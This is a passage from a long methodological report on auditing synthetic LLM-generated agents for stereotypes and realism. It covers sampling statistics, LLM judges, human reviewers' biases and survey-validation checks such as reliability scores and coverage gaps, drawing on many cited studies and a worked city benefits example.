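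Small tests leave a lot of room for error even when every result is good. Li, Hao and colleagues tested whether agents would act out traits such as politeness in surveys, chats, websites and apps. For each trait in each setting, they ran five agents with the trait and five with its opposite, and an LLM judge (a model that scores another model's output) decided whether each had behaved as its profile required. The overall success rate of 91.5% comes from 400 trials and is fairly precise. But five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, but it is inaccurate for samples below about 30.)

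### A random sample of the city's agents

Suppose the city's auditors read 96 agents chosen at random. If the population were correct, the sample would include about four members of the group that makes up 4% of adults, but 26% of such samples would include two or fewer by chance. If the population had only 220 members of the group instead of 400, about 65% of samples would include two or fewer. An auditor who finds two members therefore can't tell whether the group is underrepresented in the population. A program can check this by counting the group's members across all the profiles.

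Stereotypes are just as easy to miss. If 30% of the 220 agents, or 66, are stereotyped, they make up only 0.66% of the whole population. A random sample of 96 would include none of them about 53% of the time, so even perfect reviewers would miss them. Many stereotypes are recognisable only when several profiles repeat the same idea, and the chance of drawing two or more of the 66 is only about 13%.

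If the auditors instead read 50 agents drawn from the group, they could expect about 15 stereotyped ones. The chance of seeing none would be less than one in 50 million. If reviewers recognised only half of the stereotyped agents, the chance of noticing none would be about 0.03%. Fifty agents are enough to detect a large exaggeration, such as 90% of the group distrusting officials when the survey found 45%, but too few to distinguish 55% from 45%, because the margin of error can be as much as 14 points. Reading all 220 would take only 11 hours, so the city has little reason to sample from a small group that the decision could harm.

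### Choosing which agents to read

Of the common designs, only a random sample gives an unbiased fault rate for the whole population without further adjustment. But auditors must draw it from the population they want to judge, and outsiders can't always do that. The MatrAIx project page lists a set of about a million profiles as public and the full collection as private, available on request. About 60% of the public profiles come from data on real people. A random sample of 100 public profiles would include about 60 of these, while a random 100 from the full collection would probably include none.

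In a stratified sample, auditors divide the agents into groups and draw a set number from each. They can then read enough members of small groups, but they have to weight the results by each group's share of the population before combining them. Suppose one group makes up 2.2% of the population, and auditors find faults in 15 of 50 agents from that group and in five of 50 others. The raw fault rate is 20%, but the weighted estimate for all agents is 0.022 × 30% + 0.978 × 10%, or about 10.4%. Stratifying helps only with groups that the auditors have thought of and that the profiles record.

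When auditors compare fault rates between many groups, they have to allow for gaps that arise by chance, as with the DPD. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they failed to do this in an earlier draft. They found that the spread of scores across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeated runs, and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that the ratio would be about 2.25 if there were no disparity.

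Auditors can also choose the agents most likely to have a fault, or those whose faults would do the most harm. For example, the city could read every agent in the group who loses benefits. If it used HAG, it could read more agents invented by a model than agents taken from real survey respondents. This risk-based approach probably finds the most faults per hour, but the fault rate among the selected agents will overstate the rate in the whole population. It also misses any fault that the selection rule doesn't anticipate. HAG's LLM judge rates every agent for consistency, but choosing the lowest-scoring agents for human review could steer reviewers away from stereotyped agents and towards unusual but realistic ones.

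An LLM judge that usually agrees with people may still miss profiles that need reading. Li, Wang and colleagues found that two judges, from the DeepSeek and GLM families, were each within one point of the average human rating in 94% of comparisons. They then removed required facts, such as a household's income or debts, from some of the profiles. The GLM judge lowered its completeness score in all 24 valid cases, but the DeepSeek judge did so in only two. The original comparison was unlikely to reveal this weakness because people had given the unaltered profiles full marks for completeness in 591 of 600 ratings, so a judge that gave every profile full marks would have agreed with them almost perfectly. Before the city relies on a judge to select profiles for review, it should add some deliberately stereotyped ones and count how many the judge flags.

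### Letting early results guide the search

In an adaptive audit, earlier results determine what the auditors check next. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed an adaptive method for auditing models that score text, such as a filter that rates how toxic a comment is. The method estimates how much better the filter separates toxic from harmless comments for one social group than for another.

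The method first runs the filter on a small stratified set of comments and trains two smaller models to reproduce its scores. One model is trained to produce the largest gap between the groups that is consistent with those scores, and the other the smallest, so the true gap should lie between the two. The filter then scores the comments on which the two models' predictions differ most. Each new batch of scores narrows the range, and the audit stops when the range is narrow enough.

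The adaptive method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02 on a toxicity filter that the researchers had deliberately made biased, while stratified sampling took 5,956, about 41 times as many. This was the adaptive method's most favourable result. When the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, the adaptive method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling 1,748. For a looser target of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212. In that test, the adaptive method was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

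These savings don't transfer directly to human review. Hartmann and colleagues measure them in queries to a model rather than hours of reading, and their method requires the correct answer and social group for every text in advance. For stereotyping, a person usually has to read the profile to supply the correct answer, which is the work the city wants to reduce. The method also estimates the size of a known kind of gap. The researchers contrast this with red teaming, in which testers look for as many failures as they can without estimating how common they are.

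The city could still use a simple adaptive approach by reading a few agents from every group and then concentrating on the groups that look worst. However, a group may look worst by chance. Suppose ten groups all have a true fault rate of 10% and the auditors read 20 agents from each. On average, the group with the most faulty agents will have about 4.2 in its sample of 20, which suggests a fault rate of about 21%. If the auditors then read more agents from that group, they should estimate its fault rate from the new ones alone. They should also keep reading some agents at random, in case the early results led them to overlook a problem in another group.

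### Faults that no single record shows

Even an audit that covers every record can miss a fault in the whole. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) give an example in *Memphis*. In October 2026 they had an AI model manage two human workers in Cairo, who bought parts and assembled desk lamps on its instructions. They then built a simulation of the same job, in which another model played the workers, the shopkeepers and the technicians who wired the lamps. A third model audited each run by reading all the simulation's inputs and outputs. It judged seven of the ten runs in the final round fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair.

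In Cairo, technicians had missed a promised time in three of five cases, but in the simulation, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. If real technicians miss even 27% of their deadlines, the low end of Ahmed and Khalil's estimate, the chance of 20 kept promises in a row is about 0.2%. The mismatch came from a file of facts that the simulation had to follow, which described only one technician as ever being late. Each simulated technician followed the file, "so no audit could flag the error".

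Ahmed and Khalil found the error by having models list every occasion for a delay in all ten runs and comparing the totals with those from Cairo. The simulation's overall rate of missed times was compatible with the real rate, because five real cases leave a wide margin of error. The breakdown was more informative, since every missed time in the simulation came from one shop that had withdrawn its offer to do the wiring.

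Whether the error mattered much depends on the length and timing of the delays. Ahmed and Khalil replayed the runs in which the managing model had received a page of advice. Those runs had produced an average of 9.2 lamps. Realistic delays of 30 to 60 minutes reduced output by about 0.04 lamps per run. Delays of about two hours on the day the workers collected the parts reduced it by 1.2 to 2.3 lamps.

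Reading more runs would not have helped. A fault that is invisible in any single record has a sensitivity of zero in the formula 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is zero for any n. The model's audits also had ordinary mistakes. Ahmed and Khalil checked four of the audits by hand and judged 13 of the 19 findings correct.

S²-MAS produced a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In the credit experiment, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase, whatever their credit limit. A random sample of 96 households would include about 19 of these older households. If all 19 put off the purchase, that result would still be compatible with as many as one in seven older households buying. The full count rules this out. Li, Wang and colleagues advise testing the pattern against real spending before using it to forecast demand.

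Some faults don't appear in the profiles. When Li, Hao and colleagues gave three models the same agent profiles and showed them a product page, the share of agents choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% across the models. Reviewers who read every profile could not have predicted which figure they would get, or whether any figure was close to what real customers would do.

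## How well human reviewers recognise stereotypes

Apparently nobody has measured how often reviewers recognise a stereotyped synthetic agent, but researchers have studied how people judge biased AI output in several other settings. In some, people did little better than chance, and in one they all gave the same answer. Much of the difference seems to come from what researchers showed people and asked them.

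### What 500 people wanted reviewed

After building their Atlas of 506 disparities between groups of agents, Alexander and colleagues asked 500 American adults which cases should have priority in a review of AI bias. Participants chose between two cases at a time, each with a short description of its widest gap between groups. In August 2026, 199 people made ten choices each and explained them. In October, another 301 made 20 choices each without explanations. Together they made 8,010 choices about 306 of the cases.

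Participants hardly agreed with one another. When different participants saw the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet their combined choices produced a ranking in which 36 cases were reliably above average and 34 reliably below. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, only about 17 cases stood out.

Both results can be true because a modest majority preference produces very little agreement between individuals. Suppose that 62% of people prefer one case in every pair. Two people then agree with a probability of

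0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.529

One reviewer would pick the public's preferred case 62% of the time, a majority vote among nine reviewers about 77% of the time, and a majority vote among 50 about 95% of the time. So if the city asks only one or two people which faults matter most, their answer will not be much better than a guess.

The size of a gap had little influence on the ranking. Its correlation with priority was close to zero for race and gender, and 0.26 for political ideology. Participants ranked cases higher when every agent in a group made the same choice and when the stakes were higher. The top-ranked case was about waiting for a job interview. All the White and Asian agents sat apart from the other applicants, while 13 of the 20 Pacific Islander agents joined the other applicants' conversation. The lowest-ranked case was about whether to read a child the last page of a picture book before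 bed.

Noticing unanimity is useful because real groups are rarely unanimous, but participants gave cases about gender the lowest priority even when every agent in a group made the same choice. All 20 non-binary agents made their own name tag for a class instead of taking a printed one. Participants ranked this case 276th out of 306, so an audit that followed their ranking would have reached it late. Non-binary agents also tended to choose the more private option in other situations, such as waiting for an enclosed service window.

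The researchers analysed 451 written explanations from 88 participants, which suggest a reason. Participants often treated the agents' choices as statements about real groups, then considered whether group membership was a good reason for the choice and whether the difference matched their expectations. The table gives the number of explanations of each kind.

| | Matches what the reader expects | Contradicts it, or the reader expects nothing |
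|---|---|---|
| Group is not a good reason for the choice | Stereotyping, flagged (40) | Arbitrary, flagged (27) |
| Group is a good reason for the choice | Realistic, usually set aside (28) | Distorted, flagged (51) |

The differences that participants accepted as realistic are the worrying ones, because a stereotype also seems realistic to someone who believes it. When a stranger tried the front door handle, 16 of 20 female agents set off a siren, compared with three of 20 male agents. One participant objected that this made women look scared of anyone at the door. Another thought it "definitely fits" how a woman would act. Participants could also object to a result because it broke a stereotype. When male agents called caregivers more often than female agents did, one person wrote that the numbers "just seem really off", reasoning that women pay more attention to children's needs.

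Only about 5% of the written explanations relied on stereotypes. Thirteen used a stereotype to defend a result, and nine rejected a result for contradicting one. The real share may be higher, because people don't always write down their assumptions and may not always be aware of them.

Participants also had an easier task than an auditor, because Alexander and colleagues had already found each gap, described it and told participants that it was statistically significant. The experiment therefore measures which known faults people care about, not whether they would have found them.

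### Asking whether a profile is plausible

Forms for rating synthetic agents, such as the one Chen and colleagues used for HAG, often include the question that misled these participants, which is whether the agent is realistic. A reviewer can only answer by comparing the agent with their own idea of the people it represents. If that idea is a stereotype, the reviewer will find a stereotyped agent more realistic than an unusual real person.

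Suppose, as before, that 45% of the group's real members distrust public officials, but the city's reviewers think nearly all of them do. The reviewers accept 95% of profiles that show distrust and 70% of those that don't. The table compares an accurate set of 400 agents with one in which 90% distrust officials.

| | Accurate agents | Stereotyped agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust officials | 180 | 360 |
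| Trust officials | 220 | 40 |
| Reviewers call plausible | 325 (81%) | 370 (93%) |

The stereotyped agents get the better score. If the city then deleted every profile the reviewers had rejected, the accurate set would become less accurate. The remaining 325 agents would include 171 who distrust officials, or 53% instead of 45%. A second round of the same review would raise the figure to about 60%.

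The question still helps reviewers catch contradictions, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. It is less useful for catching errors in the mix of agents, such as those Chen and colleagues found when Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on some of the Bluesky topics.

### What caregivers noticed

People who know a group well can find faults that others miss. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten caregivers and specialists, including speech therapists, about Persona-L, a tool that designers use to create and chat with a synthetic person with Down syndrome. Each participant created three of these agents and talked to one. They then looked for stereotypes in its answers, first alone and then with a classifier that flagged suspicious sentences.

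The participants thought most of the facts were right. For example, the agents mentioned picture schedules and checklists, which people with Down syndrome often find helpful. The faults were mainly in how the agents spoke. They were cheerful about everything, which several participants recognised as the stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always happy. Their answers were also long and polished. One participant said that an agent sounded like someone applying for a job, and another complained that an agent playing a 12-year-old boy talked this way.

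Participants also found a problem in the menu for creating agents, where the highest age was 40. The developers chose this limit because their data covered people aged 10 to 40. The caregivers thought it implied that people with Down syndrome die young, an assumption that medical progress has made outdated.

The classifier could not have caught either fault because it judged one sentence at a time, and a single cheerful sentence is harmless, while a menu isn't a sentence. Its test results did not reveal this weakness. It labelled 82% of test sentences correctly and scored 99% on a combined measure of misses and false alarms for stereotypes about Down syndrome. But only 34 test sentences contained such a stereotype, and GPT-4 had written most of the examples of this kind by expanding on 30 originals, so the test sentences may have closely resembled the classifier's training sentences.

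No people with Down syndrome took part, and caregivers are not a substitute for them. Some participants, despite their expertise, made generalisations of their own. One doubted that a person with Down syndrome could work as a waiter unless they were "very high functioning", and another said that teamwork was never a strength among the children she had worked with. Others stressed how much people with the condition differ. If the developers had removed the waiters to make the tool more realistic, it would no longer have represented the people with Down syndrome who do such jobs.

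### Nine raters and two charts

The clearest success comes from a small experiment in which Cao and colleagues tested whether people would see more bias in a model that scored worse on their Persona Brainstorm Audit. For the link between gender and occupation, GPT-5 mini had scored 1.13 (very high) and GPT-5 nano 0.78 (high). The researchers charted the jobs each model had given to men, women and non-binary people, then showed the charts, without the models' names, to nine people, some of whom were experts on diversity.

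All nine reviewers rated GPT-5 mini exactly one step worse than the other model on a four-point scale. If each had guessed at random which model was worse, the chance of all nine picking GPT-5 mini would have been one in 512. They agreed less about how bad the models were. Five matched the formula's labels for both models, and the other four rated both one step lower.

However, each chart summarised 10,000 profiles, so a computer had already done the counting. GPT-5 mini made 41% of its non-binary people IT or software workers, which is hard to miss in a chart, but a single profile of a non-binary programmer would not stand out. The researchers had also told the raters which patterns to look for, such as groups clustered in a few jobs. The raters had no employment statistics to compare the charts with, so they might well have marked down an accurate chart of a real workforce. Cao and colleagues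 call the experiment exploratory, and it covered only one pair of models and one pair of attributes.

The charts suggest that reviewers who read the city's profiles should also see how often each trait occurs inside and outside the group. Otherwise, they have to work out the pattern from memory.

### When experts agree

An older expert review found little stereotyping. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, a different team from the makers of HAG, used GPT-4 to write profiles for testing which advertisements websites show to different people. Two design experts rated most of the profiles at 6 or more out of 7 for both credibility and stereotyping, with a high score evidently meaning few stereotypes. Their agreement was also high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

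κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For the participants in the Atlas study, it is (0.529 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.06.

The designers may have agreed more easily because they shared a profession and used a structured form, not because they were better at recognising stereotypes. Two people who miss the same stereotype will agree that nothing is wrong. The designers also rated profiles individually, for a different purpose, and the profiles came from a model that is now several generations old. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether 400 agents together misrepresent a group in the city.

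### Missing a skew and copying one

People can overlook a pattern that seems obvious once someone has described it. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three online experiments in which 769 people assessed an AI system that reads emotions from faces. The researchers showed participants some of the pictures the system had supposedly learned from. The lead researcher, S. Shyam Sundar, explains in *PSU study*, a local news report, that all the happy faces in one set were White and all the unhappy ones were Black.

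According to Penn State, where Sundar works, most participants did not notice bias. They judged the system by how well it performed for each race rather than by the pictures. Black participants were more likely than White participants to notice it, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

This supports having members of the group on the city's panel. But if people notice bias mainly when it makes their own group look bad, these members may overlook flattering stereotypes and stereotypes about others. The experiments also suggest that reviewers should see the simulation's results for each group, such as who loses benefits, because people seem to find unequal results more persuasive than unbalanced examples.

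Reviewers may also adopt a machine's bias. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants received recommendations that appeared to come from a language model, but the researchers had set how much these favoured one race.

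Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. They followed moderately biased recommendations, whichever race these favoured. When the bias was severe, participants' choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The 90% figure in the title of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* probably refers to the most biased condition, not the average.

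Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report in *No Thoughts Just AI* that participants could be swayed by the AI's recommendations even when they thought those recommendations were poor. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links groups with qualities, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status.

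Psychologists call this tendency to defer to machines automation bias. It is a serious problem for an audit because people who judge fairly on their own may stop doing so once they have seen a model's answer. A reviewer with clear evidence of a fault might be less likely to defer than someone choosing between equally good candidates. Still, the sociology students' agreement with GPT-4o when checking HAG is weaker evidence because they had apparently seen the model's answers before giving their own.

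### Help from machines

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools that help reviewers decide where to look for failures and assess what they find. They gave 71 students 12 minutes to find failures in a shopping chatbot without AI help and 12 minutes with it. One program suggested things to try. Another, the detector, assessed whether the chatbot had failed, in what way and how badly. A third drafted the report.

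Students tried an average of 3.3 different approaches with the suggestions and 2.5 without them. The share of attempts that made the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although the students judged the failures themselves and the detector may have influenced them. Six students said that the suggestions also narrowed their thinking, for example by leading them to write in the same style.

Students did much less of their own thinking about the verdicts. The detector flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. This agreement doesn't prove that they trusted the detector blindly, because it could have been right. But the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes, so they accepted many of its labels for attempts they did not think had worked.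 Some also complained that it reported too much.

Four professionals who evaluate AI systems then reviewed the results. They wanted to know how reliable the auditing programs were, when the developers had last updated them and why the programs suggested particular tests. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Another worried that the suggestions would "converge upon averages", which is also a common fault in synthetic agents. Park and colleagues add that auditors should record which version of each program they used, because a new version could report fewer failures even if the system under test had not improved.

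An LLM judge has a further weakness when it shares the generator's assumptions. Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, reviewed 81 articles about AI-written profiles. In some of them, the same model both wrote the profiles and judged them. If a model associates the group with distrust of officials, it may write distrustful agents and then rate them as realistic. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different models often share stereotypes. (Even this flawed check would be an improvement on much current practice, as 45% of the articles included no evaluation at all.)

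The city could get more from a judge by asking it to find passages than to give a score. For example, the judge could quote every sentence in which a relative makes a decision for the agent. People would then decide whether the pattern is a stereotype, and they could check a sample of the other profiles for cases the judge missed.

### Setting up the city's panel

The city could appoint nine reviewers: three members of the group, three people who advise claimants or handle their cases, and three residents with no connection to either. The three group members should differ in age, disability and experience of officials, because one person can't speak for everyone. Advisers will know about problems that many claimants share, but because they mostly meet people who need help, they may think the whole group needs it.

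The review form should ask which details seem to come from the agent's group and whether anything else in the profile explains them, rather than whether the agent is plausible. It should also ask whether the same detail would seem odd in someone outside the group. Reviewers shouldn't have to guess how common a trait is, because the city's survey can show that. A few worked examples would help, but the training should be short and tactful. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* describes an experiment in which coaching made people more aware of bias in AI images but also frustrated them, with some resenting what felt like "a slap on the wrist".

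**Blinding.** Reviewers should record their verdicts before they see those of an LLM judge or of other reviewers. The city can also hide the group label, much as Alexander and colleagues hid the tested attribute when they screened their situations. For example, it could mix 50 profiles from the group with 50 others, remove labels and other direct clues such as names, and ask reviewers which agents belong to the group. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. If reviewers got 90% right for the agents but only 65% for similar descriptions of real residents, the generator would be making group membership too obvious.

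**Seeded faults.** The city can test its reviewers in the same way as an LLM judge, by adding deliberately stereotyped profiles. It should also add descriptions of real members of the group who don't fit the stereotype, with their consent and with identifying details changed, to show whether reviewers reject unusual people. Let s be the share of seeded stereotypes that reviewers flag, a the share of real people they wrongly flag, and f the share of the city's agents they flag. The estimated share of agents that are stereotyped is then

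p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a reviewer flags 12 of 20 seeded stereotypes, three of 20 real people and 12 of 50 agents. Then p is (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15), or 20%, so about ten of the 50 agents are stereotypes. The reviewer would have caught about six of these and missed four, and the other six flagged agents would be sound. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 seeds, the reviewer's true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the city should use more seeds if it can. The seeded stereotypes also need to be as subtle as those the generator is likely to produce. If they are too obvious, reviewers will seem better at spotting stereotypes than they are, and the estimate of p will be too low.

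If two of the panel's three members of the group find a portrayal demeaning and everyone else accepts it, a majority vote would approve it by seven to two. Such splits are probably common, since 31 of the Atlas's cases received opposing interpretations. The city should record each reviewer's verdict, reasons and part of the panel. When reviewers disagree about how common a trait is, the auditors can check the survey. No survey of the trait will settle whether a portrayal is demeaning, so in those cases the auditors should either change the profiles or explain in writing why they kept them.

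## What survey validation tests that an agent audit leaves out

The city's panel can judge whether the agents look like stereotypes, but not whether real residents would give the same answers. Survey researchers have a standard set of checks for how far they can trust people's answers. They examine who could have been chosen, who didn't reply, whether people understood the questions, whether they answer the same way twice, and whether a set of questions measures what it should. They call the combined effect of problems in these areas total survey error. Most of the checks have a counterpart for synthetic agents, but several work differently, and one works in reverse.

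### Why 40,000 agents can be worth three interviews

A survey usually starts from a sampling frame, a list of the people who could be chosen, such as a city's address register. If researchers choose people from it at random, they can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true value by chance.

A silicon sample, a set of model-generated answers used in place of human ones, has no sampling error in this sense because nobody drew it from a population. A program can still calculate a margin of error, but it only shows how much the result would vary if the same model ran again. The typical error has two parts:

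typical error = √( bias² + p(1 − p) / n )

Here n is the number of agents, p is the average share of them who give a certain answer, and the bias is the gap between p and the true share. Suppose, as before, that 50% of the group's real members would appeal but only 20% of the agents would. The margin of error is 3.9 points with 400 agents and 0.4 points with 40,000, but the typical error is 30 points in both cases. A random survey of three members of the group would be about as accurate, since its standard error is 0.5 / √3, or 29 points. Even if the bias were only five points, no number of agents would be more accurate than a random survey of about 100 members.

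*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), avoids the term "synthetic sample" for this reason. It also advises against reporting the number of agents, because that number depends on technical details such as how often a program retries a question and is a poor indicator of quality.

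### What the professional codes require

AAPOR's revised code of ethics (2026) defines respondents as human beings and excludes AI-generated answers. The Executive Council unanimously approved the revision and put it to a member vote, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters*. Rothschild and colleagues add that nobody should call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers who use agents should disclose what the AI did, whether and how people checked it, and how many humans answered. Under these rules, Heartland Forward could not have called its maternal health simulation a poll and would have had to report how many answers came from people.

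The international code for market research, from the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR, takes a similar position. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) defines a person as a human being, as distinct from a "synthetic persona". Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* explains that the code requires researchers to disclose the role of AI, any blind spots and the extent of human oversight, and to tell the public when they have used synthetic data.

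The rules from Rothschild and colleagues are mainly about honesty. They deliberately prescribe no method of validation, so a company that had checked nothing could apparently comply by saying so. Polling organisations differ on whether to use agents. Pew does not simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Gallup has built agents from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel and is comparing the agents' answers with its own survey estimates before it considers wider use.

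### Missing people and missing ignorance

Coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves people out. An address register, for instance, may omit people who sleep in hostels or on friends' sofas. The closest equivalent for agents is the generator's list of permitted values. In the tool for simulating people with Down syndrome, the age menu stopped at 40. But the model behind the agents may also contain much more information about some groups than others, and no list shows this. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that synthetic answers are least accurate for the populations that cost most to reach, which are also the populations where simulation saves the most money.

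Non-response biases a survey when the people who ignore it differ from those who answer. Researchers check and correct for this by calling people back, comparing early and late replies, and weighting the results. Agents fail to answer for other reasons. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on eleven tests, using data from 20 human sources. One personality question asked for a rating of the phrase "Tell the truth". In 478 of 512 attempts, Gemma 4 gave no rating and asked for a phrase to rate, apparently because it had read "Tell the truth" as an instruction.

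Such failures can make a model look better than it is. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked a small Llama model for the probability of each answer to American survey questions, 57% of its replies were unusable. It was right 51% of the time when it gave a usable reply, but 22% of the time overall. The city should count unusable replies for each group, although it can't learn from them which residents would ignore a real survey.

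Agents also answer too many factual questions correctly. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, giving some agents only seven demographic details and others about 175 of a real person's survey answers. On questions about money and numbers, the demographic agents gave too many correct answers and said "don't know" too rarely. Their opinions also clustered near the average. The fuller profiles reduced both faults but didn't remove them. This matters for the city's question about appeals, since some residents won't appeal because they don't know they can. If every agent responds as if it understands the procedure, the simulation can't show how many people need a clearer letter.

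### Asking the same question twice

Before a survey goes out, researchers test the questions. They may ask a few people what they think a question means, or give different wordings to random halves of a sample. Agents can help find mechanical faults, such as a questionnaire that asks childless people about their children. They are less useful for finding wording that confuses people, because they don't react to wording the way people do.

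Researchers also repeat questions to see how stable the answers are. For people, more stability usually means a better question. For agents, the right amount is whatever people show, and Chidichimo and colleagues found that models often miss it:

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when a personality question is repeated | 73% | From 54% (Qwen) to 99% (Gemma) |
| Same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | 85% | 90% for Llama 4 Scout, 100% for the other eight |
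| Contradictory answers to opposite statements about oneself | 8% | 21% for Scout, 24% for Qwen |
| Belief falls at least once as stated scientific agreement rises | 48% | 0% for all nine |
| Change in one option's share when the order of options is reversed | −4.4 points | −10.6 for Mistral, +0.5 for Qwen |

Scout contradicted itself more than twice as often as people did. A check for stability alone would miss this and rate Scout more reliable than people, because it repeated its answers about 93% of the time.

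Park, Zou and colleagues gave participants the same survey again two weeks later and divided the accuracy of each person's interview-based agent by that person's own consistency. If a woman gave the same answer to 80% of the questions both times and her agent matched her on 68%, the agent would score 68 / 80, or 85%. That was also the interview agents' average score on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. It means that the agents came fairly close to the best anyone could expect given how often people change their answers, not that 85% of the agents' answers were right.

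### When a higher reliability score is a bad sign

Researchers often measure a trait with several questions and add up the answers. To check that the questions belong together, they calculate a reliability score called Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to each question vary by similar amounts, it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the answers. Suppose the city asks five questions about trust in officials. If r is 0.3 among residents, α is 0.68, slightly below the 0.7 that researchers often want. If r is 0.8 among the agents, α is 0.95. A researcher who saw only the agents' score would think the questionnaire excellent. In fact, the model may have decided that each agent is either trusting or distrustful and answered all five questions accordingly, whereas a real resident may trust the housing office and dislike the police.

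Reliability also doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. To test that, researchers check whether questions about different traits stay distinct and whether scores are related to something measured separately. In a recent American household survey, the correlation between questions on the same topic was about 0.20 higher than between questions on different topics. For the four models with usable results, this difference ranged from −0.09 to 0.07, so their answers barely separated the topics. In another data set, people's skill with numbers correlated at 0.28 with their choice in a gambling problem. For agents that GPT-5.6 Sol played from demographic profiles, the correlation was 0.11.

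Success on one test did not carry over to others. Qwen's answers to a personality questionnaire came closest to the human distribution, although 38% of them would have had to change to match it. But Qwen also contradicted itself most often. Grok predicted best how the stated source of a political argument would change people's ratings of it, with an average error of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Opus 5's average error was 1.10 points, about twice the average human effect.

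Chidichimo and colleagues work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulations of this kind and gains if customers adopt its test. But they tested general-purpose models instead of their own product, and their findings are unflattering to the industry. They also decline to set a single pass mark, because a study of average opinion needs different evidence from a study of how people react to a price rise.

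### Real people with no matching agent

While all these tests compare answers, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compare whole people in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Their respondent coverage gap measures how far real people are from the agents most like them.

Suppose four residents and four agents rate their trust in officials and their confidence with forms from 0 to 10:

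| Residents (trust, confidence) | Agents (trust, confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 9 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 8 |
| 8, 8 | 8, 2 |
| 9, 9 | 9, 1 |

The answers to each question are 1, 2, 8 and 9 in both columns, so checking one question at a time would show a perfect match. But two of the residents distrust officials and also struggle with forms, and no agent does both. Those residents may be the people who most need help with an appeal.

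To calculate the gap, define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers, as a share of the scale. Each resident is 0.1 from the most similar other resident. The nearest agent is 0.4 from the first and last residents and 0.3 from the other two. The coverage gap is

largest distance from a resident to the nearest agent / largest distance from a resident to the nearest other resident = 0.4 / 0.1 = 4

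With more people, Kumagae and Kaneko use the 95th percentile instead of the largest distance, so a few very unusual people don't decide the result. A score of 1 means the agents represent people as well as a second sample of real people would.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and an election study. For each combination of demographic details, they compared 100 agents with 100 people. They also tested three statistical methods that use no language model. The first draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. The second, a latent class model, divides people into two types and draws answers independently within each type. The third, a copula, reproduces the human distribution for each question and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related.

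| Source of answers | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than shuffled answers. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. They therefore also adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution for each question. This lowered the models' scores on the World Values Survey to between 1.13 and 1.15, which was better than independent draws but still worse than the other two methods. The six models were also fairly small. Larger models, more reasoning and a full record of each agent's earlier answers usually helped, but no model beat the copula.

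Adding agents reduces this gap, because a larger crowd is more likely to include an agent similar to any given person, but the improvement is slow. With 10,000 agents per combination instead of 100, three of the models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 on part of the World Values Survey data. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that these models would need at least 500,000 agents per combination to reach 1.

Some of the models produced agents with combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. Others, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced agents that clustered around typical people. Each of these agents was close to some real person, so the city's reviewers would probably find it believable.

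### Comparing agents with simpler forecasts

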